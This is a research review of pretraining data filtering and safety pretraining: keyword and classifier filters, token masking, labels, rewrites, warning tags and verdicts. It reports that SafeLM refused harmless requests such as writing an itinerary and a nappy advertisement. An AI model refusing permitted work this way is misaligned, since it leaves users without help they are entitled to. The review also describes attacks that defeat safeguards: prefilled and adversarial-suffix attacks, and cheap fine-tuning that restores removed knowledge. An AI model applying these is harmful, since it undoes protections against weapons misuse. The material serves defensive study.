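The developer first has to decide what the model should not learn. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) took its definition from WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge related to weapons. The biology questions cover six topics, including the history of bioterrorism and the genetic engineering of viruses, and are harmless enough to publish. A developer could equally target text about AI, as in the four-model experiment, or a political opinion. *Position* (2026) argues that filtering methods built for safety also work for censorship, and that anyone who manipulates public data this way can influence other developers' models without those developers knowing.

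The next step is to collect labelled examples for a classifier. O'Brien and colleagues had 198,184 documents, a mixture of biology texts labelled by experts and general texts labelled by a language model. For *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues had no labelled documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so they used a language model to write some.

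To reduce the computation needed for classification, O'Brien and colleagues first screened documents against a list of keywords, which a language model had extracted from 24,453 documents on the target topics. The 91.58% of pretraining documents with fewer than two listed terms stayed in the corpus without further checks. ModernBERT, a small classifier, then checked the rest. The team estimates that ModernBERT used 0.83% as much computing power as training the language model, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 processors.

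A classifier gives each document a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which to delete. Suppose the score p is an accurate probability that the document is harmful. Let H be the cost of keeping a harmful document and B the cost of deleting a harmless one. Keeping the document then costs pH on average and deleting it costs (1 − p)B, so the developer should delete it when

p > B / (B + H)

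If keeping a harmful document is nine times as bad as deleting a harmless one, documents should be deleted when their probability of being harmful is above 0.1. Chen and colleagues report their main result at a threshold of 0.939. If their scores were accurate probabilities, using that threshold would mean treating the deletion of a harmless document as about 15 times as bad as keeping a harmful one. But classifier scores are often poor estimates of probability, so it is safer to try several thresholds and test the resulting models.

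The formula also treats every document separately, but the same fact may appear in many of them. Suppose 50 documents contain a poison recipe and the filter has an independent 90% chance of catching each one. On average it misses five, and the chance that it catches all 50 is 0.5%. If the chance for each document is 99%, the chance of catching all 50 is about 60%. A developer who wants to keep the recipe out of the training data entirely therefore needs very high recall, which usually means deleting many harmless pages.

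Deleting documents also makes the corpus smaller and changes its mix of subjects. A filtered model might do worse simply because it trained on less text, or on less science. Chen and colleagues therefore filtered a larger pool, so that the filtered and unfiltered datasets had the same number of examples. O'Brien and colleagues repeated some text when training their filtered models to reach the same number of tokens. In one version, they also replaced the documents removed from the midtraining data with others that contained listed keywords but that ModernBERT had not flagged, which kept the amount of science about the same.

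The developer can then train two models from scratch, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data, with everything else the same. Comparing them on the target subject shows whether the filter worked, and tests on neighbouring subjects show what else it removed.

### Anthropic's weapons experiment

Chen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, compared six ways of scoring documents, including variants of the five approaches in this table.

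| Approach | How it scores a document | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned classifier | A small language model learns from labelled harmful and harmless text | Moderate |
| Prompted classifier | Claude 3.5 Sonnet judges the document against written rules | High |
| Holdout loss | One model has seen harmful text and another has not; a document is suspicious if the first predicts it much better | High |
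| FastText | A simple program learns which words and word pairs are typical of harmful text | Low |
| Named entities | A program counts how densely the document mentions listed terms | Lowest |

To test the classifiers, the team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ordinary chemistry and biology exam questions, which produced harmless documents. A version of the model without safety training answered WMDP questions, which produced harmful ones. The researchers then calculated F1, a score that combines precision P and recall R:

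F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The prompted classifier scored 0.96 and the fine-tuned one 0.94. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over a whole corpus would have cost too much, so the team used the small fine-tuned classifier for scanning. Combining it with the named-entity list gave no consistent benefit. Filtering with the prompted classifier as a second step slightly raised the trained model's score on weapons questions instead of lowering it.

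Chen and colleagues suspect that the artificial documents were too unlike real ones. Each one was a language model's direct answer to an exam question, whereas a real document might be a long thesis with one dangerous paragraph, or a news story that names a nerve agent but doesn't explain how to make it. The researchers also suggest that a classifier can learn a subtle definition of harm better from examples than from written rules. They didn't test these explanations separately. The gap of 0.02 on artificial documents was a poor predictor of which filter would make the safer model.

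The fine-tuned classifier worked best alone. At the chosen threshold, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%, and the margin over guessing shrank from 8.7 points to 5.8:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 = 33%

Anthropic reported this as a 33% reduction. If a model can answer a share k of the questions without guessing and picks at random on the rest, its accuracy is k + (1 − k)/4. By this estimate, the unfiltered model could answer 11.6% of the questions without guessing and the filtered model 7.7%, a difference of about four questions in every hundred.

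Each accuracy figure has a margin of ±0.4 points. If these margins are independent standard errors, the true reduction could plausibly be from 22% to 44%. The reported reduction could also be too high if the team chose the threshold after seeing the results.

The filter caused no significant drop in general knowledge, prose or code. Mathematics scores were noisier, rising at some thresholds and falling at others. These results suggest that a filter can target weapons knowledge fairly precisely, but the unfiltered model had little of that knowledge to lose. Chen and colleagues also did not establish whether further training could restore the knowledge.

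### A model that never studied biological threats

O'Brien and colleagues, at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tested this by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, including 50 billion in midtraining. They preferred to delete too much rather than too little. Their stronger filter skipped ModernBERT and deleted every document the keyword list flagged, or 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of midtraining documents. A weaker version used ModernBERT during midtraining and deleted only 4.96% of the documents in that stage, so ModernBERT classified nearly half of the flagged documents as harmless.

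The team found a serious weakness in the usual test: always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, because the correct answers tend to be longer. The Anthropic result should therefore also be read with caution, since a model may score above chance partly by using such clues rather than knowledge.

O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also used a harder format in which the model rates each possible answer without seeing the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance. They found no loss of general knowledge or common sense in the filtered models.

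They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on text about biological threats. After about 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens, the filtered models still showed substantial resistance to relearning it. In earlier studies, safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a finished model so that harmful text disrupts its internal activity. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but didn't improve the filtered models' knowledge of biological threats.

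Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and was more resistant when the prompt included 16 example questions with answers. Combining the two methods gave the best protection overall. Adding deliberately false documents about biological threats did not help, and often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the models learned to exploit clues in the questions even from false biology.

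Some researchers expect filtering to work better on precise facts, which come from a small part of the corpus, than on general tendencies such as rudeness, which require no specialised knowledge.

### Dangerous information in the prompt

Filtering did not stop the models from using information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, each easy to answer with the abstract but hard for a non-expert without it. When the prompt included the abstract, filtered and unfiltered models both did well. Filtering had removed the facts but not the general ability to read and summarise a scientific text.

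Circuit breaking did interfere with this, so it covered a gap that filtering left. But no defence, including the two combined, withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

This limitation matters most for chatbots that search the web. O'Brien and colleagues respond that a person who can search for dangerous information gains little from a model that can also search for it. This may be true for single facts, but in the Government Accountability Office's tests, the useful help was combining known facts into a plan. A filtered model with a search tool might provide much of the same help, although nobody has repeated the office's tests on one.

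### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or delete a whole page. If a long biography of a chemist includes one paragraph on making a poison, the filter must either lose the biography or leave the recipe in the corpus. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed only the tokens about medicine, which they used as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They wanted their models to retain knowledge of biology.

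They tried two methods. Both change the next-token loss to

L = −Σ m_t log p(x_t | x_<t)

where m_t is 0 if the token at position t is medical and 1 otherwise. With loss masking, that is the only change. The model still reads medical words as context for later words, but training never rewards it for predicting them. With token removal, the training program also replaces every medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it. Masking keeps the text coherent, but it lets the model learn something about how medical words relate to the rest. Removal prevents this and leaves gaps in the text.

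Labelling individual tokens by hand would be slow, so Rathi and Radford used an existing tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject. They found 600 features related to medicine. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them, and neighbouring tokens also counted if they activated at least one. This let the method label all of "insert the catheter" rather than just the last word. They then trained a small classifier to predict these labels with little compute.

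In models with 521 million parameters, the researchers varied the share of filtered tokens between 3% and 50%. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did.

They also trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the effect of filtering as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = compute used by the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

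After token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than one seven-thousandth of the computing power, a slowdown of over 7,000 times. With document filtering, the slowdown was about 30 times. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

The 7,000 figure is probably less certain than the ranking of the two methods. The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the recommended amount of data for each size, training compute grows roughly with the square of the parameter count, so the largest model needs about 870 times as much compute as the smallest. An unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less compute than the largest would be smaller than any of these models, so the figure seems to rely on extrapolating the trend.

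The largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, while token filtering only slightly reduced performance in biology. When asked ordinary health questions, the models often wrote nonsense, such as the claim that bone cysts are "a type of bacteria". They could still learn to refuse medical questions.

The method is sensitive to labelling errors. The best classifier disagreed with the original labels on about 11% of tokens, and when the researchers randomly flipped some of its decisions, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. Lowering the threshold for removing text can compensate. A low enough threshold removes nearly all the medical text along with some of the rest, and a large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what is left. But the more aggressive filters also reduced performance on other subjects.

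### What it costs to undo a filter

A compute slowdown measures how little a model learned about the filtered subject in pretraining. An attacker who has the model's weights (its internal numbers) only needs to teach it that subject, which can take much less compute than training a new model.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured how much fine-tuning it takes to offset the removal of medical text from training data, using models of up to 1.03 billion parameters. They removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the corpus, and trained models on the rest. They then fine-tuned each model on medical articles until it could predict new ones as well as a model trained on the full corpus. The largest model needed only 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning, about 0.0005% of the amount it had already been trained on.

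Using some of the removed text to train against medical knowledge worked better than filtering alone. After every 50 ordinary training steps, one extra step made the model worse at predicting medical documents. Undoing this took 2.09 million tokens, 20 times as many as after filtering alone. The model's prediction of general text hardly changed, but its answers to biology questions worsened slightly more than with filtering.

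*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of words. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, with almost no loss on other proteins. The effect was stronger in larger models. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance, at a cost of at most about $80 even for a model with 3 billion parameters.

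The table compares these results with the earlier attack on filtered language models.

| Study and method | Parameters | Test | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering | 1.03 billion | Predict medical articles as well as an unfiltered model | 0.10 million tokens |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filtering and suppression | 1.03 billion | Same | 2.09 million tokens |
| O'Brien and colleagues, filtering | 6.9 billion | Answer questions about biological threats | Resisted attacks of up to 305 million tokens |
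| Maiwald and colleagues, filtering | 3 billion | Predict viral proteins as well as an unfiltered model | 12 to 20 hours on one H100 processor |

Much of the gap between 0.10 million and 305 million tokens probably comes from differences in the tests. A model can get better at predicting medical articles by learning their style and vocabulary, which takes little text, but to answer a question about a particular virus, it has to learn the specific fact. The studies also differ in model size, subject and filter, so the table can't show which filter is strongest.

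Even 305 million tokens is cheap to process. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the attacks by O'Brien and colleagues would cost about $50 in computing time, and that someone who already had suitable text could reverse the filter for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues agree that computing power is a weak barrier and expect suitable text to be harder to obtain. Building the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000, and genuinely dangerous material might take more expertise to assemble. As a precaution, O'Brien and colleagues did not release the documents that their filter had removed. Suitable data is easier to obtain for viral proteins, because public databases contain their sequences.

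It is unclear how the durability of filtering changes with model size. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed less retraining, as a share of their pretraining, to recover what filtering had removed, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. The results may differ because Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of pretraining data, whereas Rathi and Radford gave larger models more.

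### What a stand-in can show

Small models contain too little knowledge about weapons for researchers to measure the effect of removing it, and experiments with dangerous text would be hard to publish safely. Medicine avoids both problems. It has plenty of text, established exams and a closely related field, biology, so it is well suited to comparing filters and measuring how precisely each one removes the target material.

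Those same qualities make medicine unlike the real target, weapons knowledge, which is rarer and often overlaps with ordinary chemistry and biology. A classifier therefore has fewer examples to learn from and a less clear boundary to learn. But a fact that appears in only a few documents may be easier to remove completely. An experiment that suppresses medical knowledge by deleting 20% of a corpus can't show how much chemistry a developer would have to delete to keep a model from helping with a nerve agent.

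The WMDP questions are closer to the real concern, but they test only whether a model recognizes facts. Someone making a weapon would also need practical skill and help when something went wrong. A model's score could therefore understate or overstate its ability to give useful laboratory advice or plan an experiment.

A highly capable model may also recover more of the removed information than these small models could. MedSafetyWorld's models inferred harmful answers from statements that a perfect filter had kept. Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering may become more effective as models grow, up to a point, and then less effective as they become able to learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses.

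### What laboratories disclose

According to Rathi and Radford, most leading laboratories use some basic data filtering for safety. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that developers who mentioned filtering did not say precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the results. Documents from 2026 add little detail.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on filtering in its description of training data, and that sentence names only personal information. OpenAI credits some of the model's better alignment to the composition of its pretraining data, but its summary of the improvements doesn't explain what changed. The company's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published under the EU's AI Act, confirms that the training data includes text from Common Crawl and that OpenAI filtered it "for quality and safety". It lists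 keyword rules, classifiers and comparison with known illegal files as methods for excluding illegal material. It gives no removal rates and doesn't mention weapons knowledge.

Anthropic is similarly brief. Its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports using "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". Its June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 uses almost the same words. Neither description specifies whether any classifier screened for weapons knowledge.

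If a filter removed weapons material from the September model's training data, it left a lot behind. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, but Fable, the public version, has extra safeguards that block dangerous uses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists the main protections against such weapons as classifiers on the model's use, access controls, continual testing for ways around the safeguards, and security against theft, and it does not include data filtering among them.

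A company has practical reasons to prefer these protections. A narrow filter may leave most of the relevant science in the training data, and a broad one could make the model much less useful to chemists and biologists. The company can also update a classifier within days of discovering a new attack, whereas changing the pretraining data means training a new model. But once the company publishes the model's weights, anyone can run it without the classifiers, so filtering is more useful to developers of open models.

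Some developers of open biology models already filter harmful material from their training data. Maiwald and colleagues report that the makers of Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect plants, animals and other complex organisms, and that the makers of ESM3-open left out many viral proteins. Filtering for general language models is often less specific. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that Beam's developers removed sexual content and sensitive personal data, and that they will add filters for individual harms in future training.

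Rathi and Radford suggest that companies with closed models could offer two versions, one trained on filtered data for the public and one trained on all the data for approved users. The developer could make the second by training the first on the removed material, instead of training a new model from scratch. Unlike Fable and Mythos, the two versions would have different knowledge, so a user who got past the public version's safeguards could get less of the removed material from it.

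## Adding the missing context instead of deleting the text

A filter that deletes the thread about drain cleaners also removes any useful information the thread contains about drains. A developer can instead keep the page and add the missing context, such as a label, a warning or an explanation. The most thorough way to do this is recontextualisation, which means rewriting harmful text to explain the danger while keeping the facts.

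### Labels for good and bad text

Conditional pretraining adds only labels to the text. A classifier scores every sentence in the corpus, and the training program puts a special token before each one to mark it as good or bad. The model trains on all the text with the usual next-token loss, so it learns what tends to follow each label. When someone uses the finished model, the software starts the output with the good label.

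If a share u of the text is unsafe, and the classifier has recall r and false-alarm rate f, then

unsafe share of text labelled good = u(1 − r) / [u(1 − r) + (1 − u)(1 − f)]

In the worked example, u was 4%. With a recall of 80% and no false alarms, a perfect imitator asked for good text would produce unsafe continuations 0.8% of the time. Deleting everything labelled bad would give the same rate. In this ideal case, labelling is no safer than filtering, but it also lets the model learn language and facts from the bad sentences.

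Korbak and colleagues tested conditional pretraining in 2023 on models with 124 million parameters. Each model generated 4,096 passages without a prompt, and a classifier estimated the probability that each passage was toxic. The average probability was 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 after conditional pretraining. The same classifier had labelled the training data, so the test could not reveal any toxicity that the classifier doesn't detect.

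The team also tried to prevent badly formatted code and leaks of personal information. Filtering was the best or second-best method for all three problems. But for code formatting and personal information, it moved the model's writing furthest from GPT-3's, which the researchers treated as a sign of lost ability. Conditional pretraining mostly matched ordinary pretraining on language tests, but filtering did better on a programming test.

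Labels worked better when they were present from the start of training. The score for personal information, measured in leaks per character, was 0.0013 with labels throughout training, 0.0018 with labels only in the second half, and 0.0023 with labels only in the last tenth. None of the models was fully secure. When another language model wrote prompts over ten rounds to provoke bad output, the scores kept rising and did not clearly level off.

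### How SafeLM's training data was made

Maini and colleagues trained SafeLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, on 600 billion tokens, combining labels with several kinds of added text. Two classifiers rate each web page from 0 (safe) to 5. The higher rating determines how the page is handled, so that fewer unsafe pages are missed.

- Pages that score 0 stay as they are.
- A language model rewrites pages that score 1 to 3.
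- Pages that score 4 or 5 provide material for refusal dialogues and moral education texts.

The boundaries are debatable. Under the scoring instructions, a sentence calling for the overthrow of a corrupt government gets a 4, the same score as encouraging self-harm.

Llama 3.1 8B, a model about five times the size of SafeLM, wrote more than 100 billion tokens of rewrites. Its prompts specified formats such as a podcast, a textbook chapter or a conversation between friends, and required every sentence to be safe on its own. Early prompts for a summary lost important details, while prompts for a script that a teacher could read to young pupils preserved more.

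One rewrite turns the page about the Duluth lynching postcard into a conversation between a parent and a child. The child asks about an old picture of people hanging from trees. The parent explains that this was a painful part of the country's history, and connects it to racism and a lack of respect for people who are different. The rewrite adds the condemnation missing from the original page, but its opening, the only part the paper prints, leaves out the town, the year and the number of victims.

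In a refusal dialogue, one speaker asks for something harmful, such as help with a fraud. The other declines politely, explains the harm and, where possible, suggests an alternative. The team replaced "User" and "Assistant" with various names and occupations to vary the dialogues. They then used Llama to rewrite the dialogues as articles in the style of educational websites, explaining the moral principle without the conversation. Like the extra documents about well-behaved AI, these texts are meant to give the model good examples to imitate.

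### What a rewrite should keep

Rewriting involves a trade-off between removing harm and preserving meaning. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, write this trade-off as a formula. Their method produces several rewrites of a hateful sentence and keeps the one with the highest

score = λ(1 − t) + (1 − λ)s

where t is the rewrite's toxicity, s is its similarity in meaning to the original, and λ sets the balance. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL on the rewritten sentences, and its chance of producing at least one toxic passage in 25 fell from 0.42 to 0.18. They did not pretrain a model on rewritten text.

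The formula suits insults, because a politer sentence can often make much the same point. A poison recipe is harder to rewrite safely, because any version close to the original meaning is still dangerous. That may be why rewriting did worse than deletion in MedSafetyWorld.

A model trained on fully rewritten pages also gets no practice in responding well to unsafe text. In *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026) keep the unsafe opening and rewrite only the next 128 tokens. They had to train the rewriter, Llama 3.1 8B, for this task because it otherwise refused to rewrite unsafe passages. A judge model compares possible continuations, including some by the model in training, and the training favours the best one. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters, this improved safety relative to ordinary pretraining by 18.5% when training continued from an existing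 model and by 14.4% when it started from scratch.

### Warning tags and safe decoding

The last part of SafeLM's method is a special token that means "potentially unsafe content". The training program inserts copies of the token at random points in unsafe passages, amounting to 5% of their length, and never in safe ones. The model learns to expect the token in unsafe text, so the probability it gives the token can serve as a warning.

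Safe Beam Search uses this warning while the model writes. An ordinary beam search extends several candidate texts at once and keeps the most probable. The safe version first calculates the probability that each candidate's next token would be the warning tag. It discards the half for which the tag is most likely, then keeps the most probable of the remaining candidates.

Suppose four candidates have probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, and their chances of being followed by the tag are 20%, 1%, 5% and 2%. An ordinary search would favour the first candidate. The safe search discards the first and third, which are the most likely to be followed by the tag, and then favours the second. Because it compares the candidates only with each other, it would still keep two if all four were dangerous.

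### Attack success after training on mathematics

Before any post-training, a standard base model completed 44% of a set of harmful prompts, compared with 11% for the safety-pretrained one. Maini and colleagues then gave all their models the same kind of post-training, including examples of refusal, and describe the resulting attack success rates as near zero. The rates differed again after fine-tuning on harmless school mathematics problems. The table gives the attack success rate after that step and the average score on nine tests of general ability, both in per cent. From the third row on, each row adds to the method in the row above.

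| Pretraining data | Attack success | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Raw web data | 38.8 | 42.8 |
| Only pages scoring 0 | 43.8 | 42.7 |
| Plus rewrites | 33.6 | 43.5 |
| Plus refusal dialogues | 25.1 | not reported |
| Plus moral education | 20.0 | 42.9 |
| Plus tags and safe decoding | about 8 | not reported |

Training on only the safest pages made the model less safe. The researchers attribute this to the model not learning how to respond to unsafe text, since it had never seen any. Adding the rewrites lowered the rate by 10.2 points compared with the model trained on only the safest pages, but by only 5.2 points compared with the raw-data model.

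The paper says that moral education brought the largest gain, but its figures show a drop of 5.1 points from moral education and 8.5 from the refusal dialogues. The team added the ingredients in one fixed order, so the results don't show how well each would work alone. For the last row, the team changed both the training data and how the model writes.

The published summary by Maini and colleagues reports a fall from 38.8% to 8.4% on standard safety tests. These rates were measured after the mathematics training, which the summary doesn't mention, so they are not the rates for a model that has just finished safety training.

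General ability hardly changed, though some of the tests were too hard for models of this size to be informative. On a broad knowledge test where guessing scores 25%, the model trained on raw data scored 27.4% and the model trained with rewrites, refusals and moral education scored 28.8%. Accuracy on trivia questions fell from 35.2% to 33.3%, so the rewrites may have lost some facts.

### Early and late tags

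The researchers also tested adding the tags after pretraining. After the mathematics training, the attack success rate was about 8% when the tags were used in pretraining and about 30% when they were added only during instruction tuning. The researchers conclude that safety has to be built in from the start.

The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of timing. The model with late tags had "standard pretraining", which seems to mean that it also lacked the rewrites, refusal dialogues and moral education. If so, late tags reduced the rate from 38.8% to about 30%, and early tags reduced it from 20.0% to about 8%. Early tags still did better, cutting the rate by more than half, compared with about a quarter for late tags. But timing would then account for much less than the 22-point difference between the two models.

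Several of the same researchers later studied timing more closely in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They trained models on safe pages and added the rewrites and other material from the start, after 20% of training, after 60%, or never. With ordinary decoding, the base models that got the additions after 20% or 60% were the safest, and the model trained only on safe pages was the least safe. With Safe Beam Search, adding them from the start worked best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the tag means.

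The study supports the finding that safe pages alone are not enough, although it reuses SafeLM's data and methods. Models that started later also trained on less of the added text, so timing and amount changed together. Amount can't be the whole explanation, because more added text didn't consistently make a model safer.

### A verdict after each passage

SafeLM's tags can appear before, within or after the words that make a passage unsafe. In Safety Reflection Pretraining, Li, Tang and colleagues, who built MedSafetyWorld, always put the label straight after the passage. A program divides each document into passages of up to 100 words, ending at the end of a sentence where possible. A small classifier then labels each passage either "Safe" or "Unsafe" with a category such as violence. An end-of-text token follows every unsafe label, which teaches the model to stop there.

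The position of a label affects what the model learns. A label placed before a sentence, as in conditional pretraining, can be predicted only from earlier text, but to predict a verdict placed after a passage, the model has to evaluate the passage itself. It is trained to do this throughout pretraining, and later it evaluates its own writing in the same way.

The team pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. On unfinished harmful prompts, the base model's attack success rate was 9.89% without verdicts and 2.92% with them. The rate fell to 1.01% when each verdict came with a hint of up to about 15 words describing what the next passage would do. A model with 20 billion parameters wrote the hints, so the smaller model may have learned from that model's writing as well as from the verdicts.

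The next table shows the percentage of requests the model complied with after post-training. The prefilled attack starts the model's reply with the first 20 characters of a harmful answer. In the suffix attack, a program searches for a string of odd-looking text that makes the model comply when added to the request.

| Where the model saw verdicts | Prefilled attack | Suffix attack, AdvBench | Suffix attack, DirectHarm4 |
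|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64.2 | 35.7 | 21.2 |
| Pretraining only | 65.5 | 60.2 | 22.4 |
| Post-training only | 17.7 | 7.4 | 4.9 |
| Both | 7.5 | 1.6 | 2.9 |

Verdicts in pretraining gave no protection if ordinary post-training followed. Verdicts in post-training mattered more, since on their own they achieved about four-fifths of the reduction in successful prefilled attacks seen with verdicts in both stages. Adding verdicts to pretraining as well raised the share of unsafe answers the model recognised from 80% to 91%.

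More frequent verdicts give the model more chances to notice that it is writing harmful text. If it recognises each unsafe passage with probability r, and its errors are independent, it misses all n passages of a harmful answer with probability (1 − r)^n. For two passages, that is 0.8% when r is 91% and 4% when r is 80%. Errors on neighbouring passages are probably related, so the real figures would be higher. The model can also write up to 100 words of harmful text before the first verdict stops it.

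The protection depends on who controls the model. Li and colleagues first assumed that a company runs the model and lets customers fine-tune it. The company could then mix a few of its own examples into the customer's data and make every answer begin with a verdict. Under those conditions, the attack success rate was 0% after harmless fine-tuning and 7% after harmful fine-tuning. The hints didn't solve the problem when neither measure was in place, as when someone downloads the model and trains it at home, and the rates were then 20.75% and 79.5%.

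### Why the two sets of results can't be compared

Both teams tested their base models on the same collection of unfinished harmful prompts. SafeLM's additions reduced the rate from 44% to 11% (a 75% cut), and the verdicts reduced it from 9.89% to 2.92% (a 70% cut). These results don't show that the methods work about equally well, or that the second is safer because 2.92% is lower than 11%.

The starting points differ too much for a direct comparison. The baseline for the verdict experiment trained on 100 billion tokens of educational pages. SafeLM trained on 600 billion tokens, according to its model page, locuslab's *safelm 1.7b*, and its corpus also included code, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. A model that has learned more may simply be better at completing a harmful prompt.

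The teams also used different judges. Maini and colleagues used a classifier that ignores vague or very short answers, while Li and colleagues told their judge to count vague answers and any sign of willingness to comply. If they used that judge on the base models, it would have raised their rates, so the difference in judges can't explain why their baseline was so much lower.

The 38.8% figure is different again, because it describes a post-trained model after fine-tuning on mathematics.

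When Li and colleagues ran their attacks on SafeLM, it complied with 60.9% of the prefilled requests, barely fewer than their baseline's 64.2%, and with about 24% of the requests in each suffix attack. The same judge scored both models, but SafeLM had trained on six times as much text and had different post-training. The team also seems to have run these attacks without Safe Beam Search, which SafeLM's tags are designed to work with.

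### Refusing harmless requests

Training on thousands of refusals could teach a model to refuse harmless requests. Maini and colleagues tested this with 300 harmless requests that sound alarming, and found that safety pretraining maintained or improved helpfulness. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they acknowledge a modest increase in over-refusal.

Li and colleagues instead tested the models on 300 everyday requests. By their count, SafeLM gave a helpful response to 88.7%, the baseline to 93.7% and the model with verdicts to 96.0%. SafeLM refused to write a Shakespeare-style itinerary for a trip to Japan, partly on the grounds that the style was culturally inappropriate. It also refused to help with an advertisement for nappies because the product was for children.

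The gap between SafeLM and the baseline is about 15 requests out of 300, slightly more than chance would usually produce. SafeLM also followed precise instructions about half as often as the baseline. The researchers attribute this to over-refusal, but the two models' different post-training data could explain some of it. When SafeLM did answer, though, its answers were often good. A judge preferred its responses to a set of reference answers 38% of the time, compared with 23% for the baseline.

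The decoding method may add to the problem. Sam and colleagues found that, with Safe Beam Search, models that had seen the tags from early in training refused slightly more everyday requests, although a larger share of the answers they did give were helpful. With ordinary decoding, seeing the tags early slightly reduced over-refusal.

### Automated judges and small models

Nearly all these results depend on one AI system grading another, and the choice of measure can affect the results more than the choice of training method. In the suffix attack on DirectHarm4, the baseline without verdicts failed to refuse 89.9% of the requests, but the judge rated it as complying with only 21.2%. Many of the answers that neither refused nor complied were presumably irrelevant or incoherent, as small models' answers often are.

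An answer that counts as a successful attack may still be useless. For example, a suffix attack made SafeLM explain how to break into a government database, but the explanation was to obtain the proper credentials. These experiments measure how readily a model complies, and they provide little evidence of how much harm its answers could do. The same rate of compliance could be far more dangerous in a much more capable model.

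It is also unclear whether bigger models would benefit as much. The advantage of verdicts persisted from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. But models that saw verdicts only in post-training got better at recognising unsafe text as they grew, so verdicts in pretraining may matter less at larger sizes. SafeLM also learned from rewrites by a larger model, and some of its improvement may come from imitating that model's caution. A company training its most capable model would have to use a weaker one to write the explanations.

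Preparing the data also takes computing time. Li and colleagues needed about 3,200 hours of graphics-processor time to add verdicts and hints to 100 billion tokens. At that rate, Olmo 3's pretraining mix would take about 190,000 hours. The researchers suggest that a developer could save much of this time by adding verdicts only to the later part of the corpus, but they have not tested how much protection would remain.

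## What is lost when harmful text is removed

A filter that deletes harmful text also deletes anything else a model could have learned from it. In Anthropic's weapons experiment, filtering caused no significant drop in general knowledge, but the strictest filter in MedSafetyWorld cut accuracy on harmless questions by about 20 percentage points. A model may also need to be trained on abusive text to recognise abuse.

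### Toxicity filters and what they cost

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters on text selected in different ways. To study toxicity, they started from a version of C4 that had not been filtered with the list of obscenities. They scored every document from 0 to 1 with Perspective API, deleted those above a threshold and trained a new model on the rest.

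The table shows percentage changes relative to the model trained on the full corpus. The last row describes a reverse filter, which deleted only the least toxic documents.

| Documents deleted | Share of corpus kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.95 | 97.7 | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Score above 0.9 | 94.9 | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Score above 0.7 | 85.8 | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
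| Score above 0.5 | 75.8 | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Score above 0.3 | 60.8 | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Score below 0.06 | 92.2 | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |

Filtering reduced toxic output, but it also made the models worse at recognising toxicity and at answering most kinds of question. The losses in recognition were small except at the strictest threshold, but they occurred even though the researchers had fine-tuned every model on labelled examples of toxic text before testing it.

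Longpre and colleagues point out that the filtered models may have answered questions worse simply because they had less text to learn from. Two of their other results suggest this isn't the only reason. A quality filter that deleted 27% of C4 improved question answering by 1.2%, and the reverse toxicity filter improved it by 1.7%.

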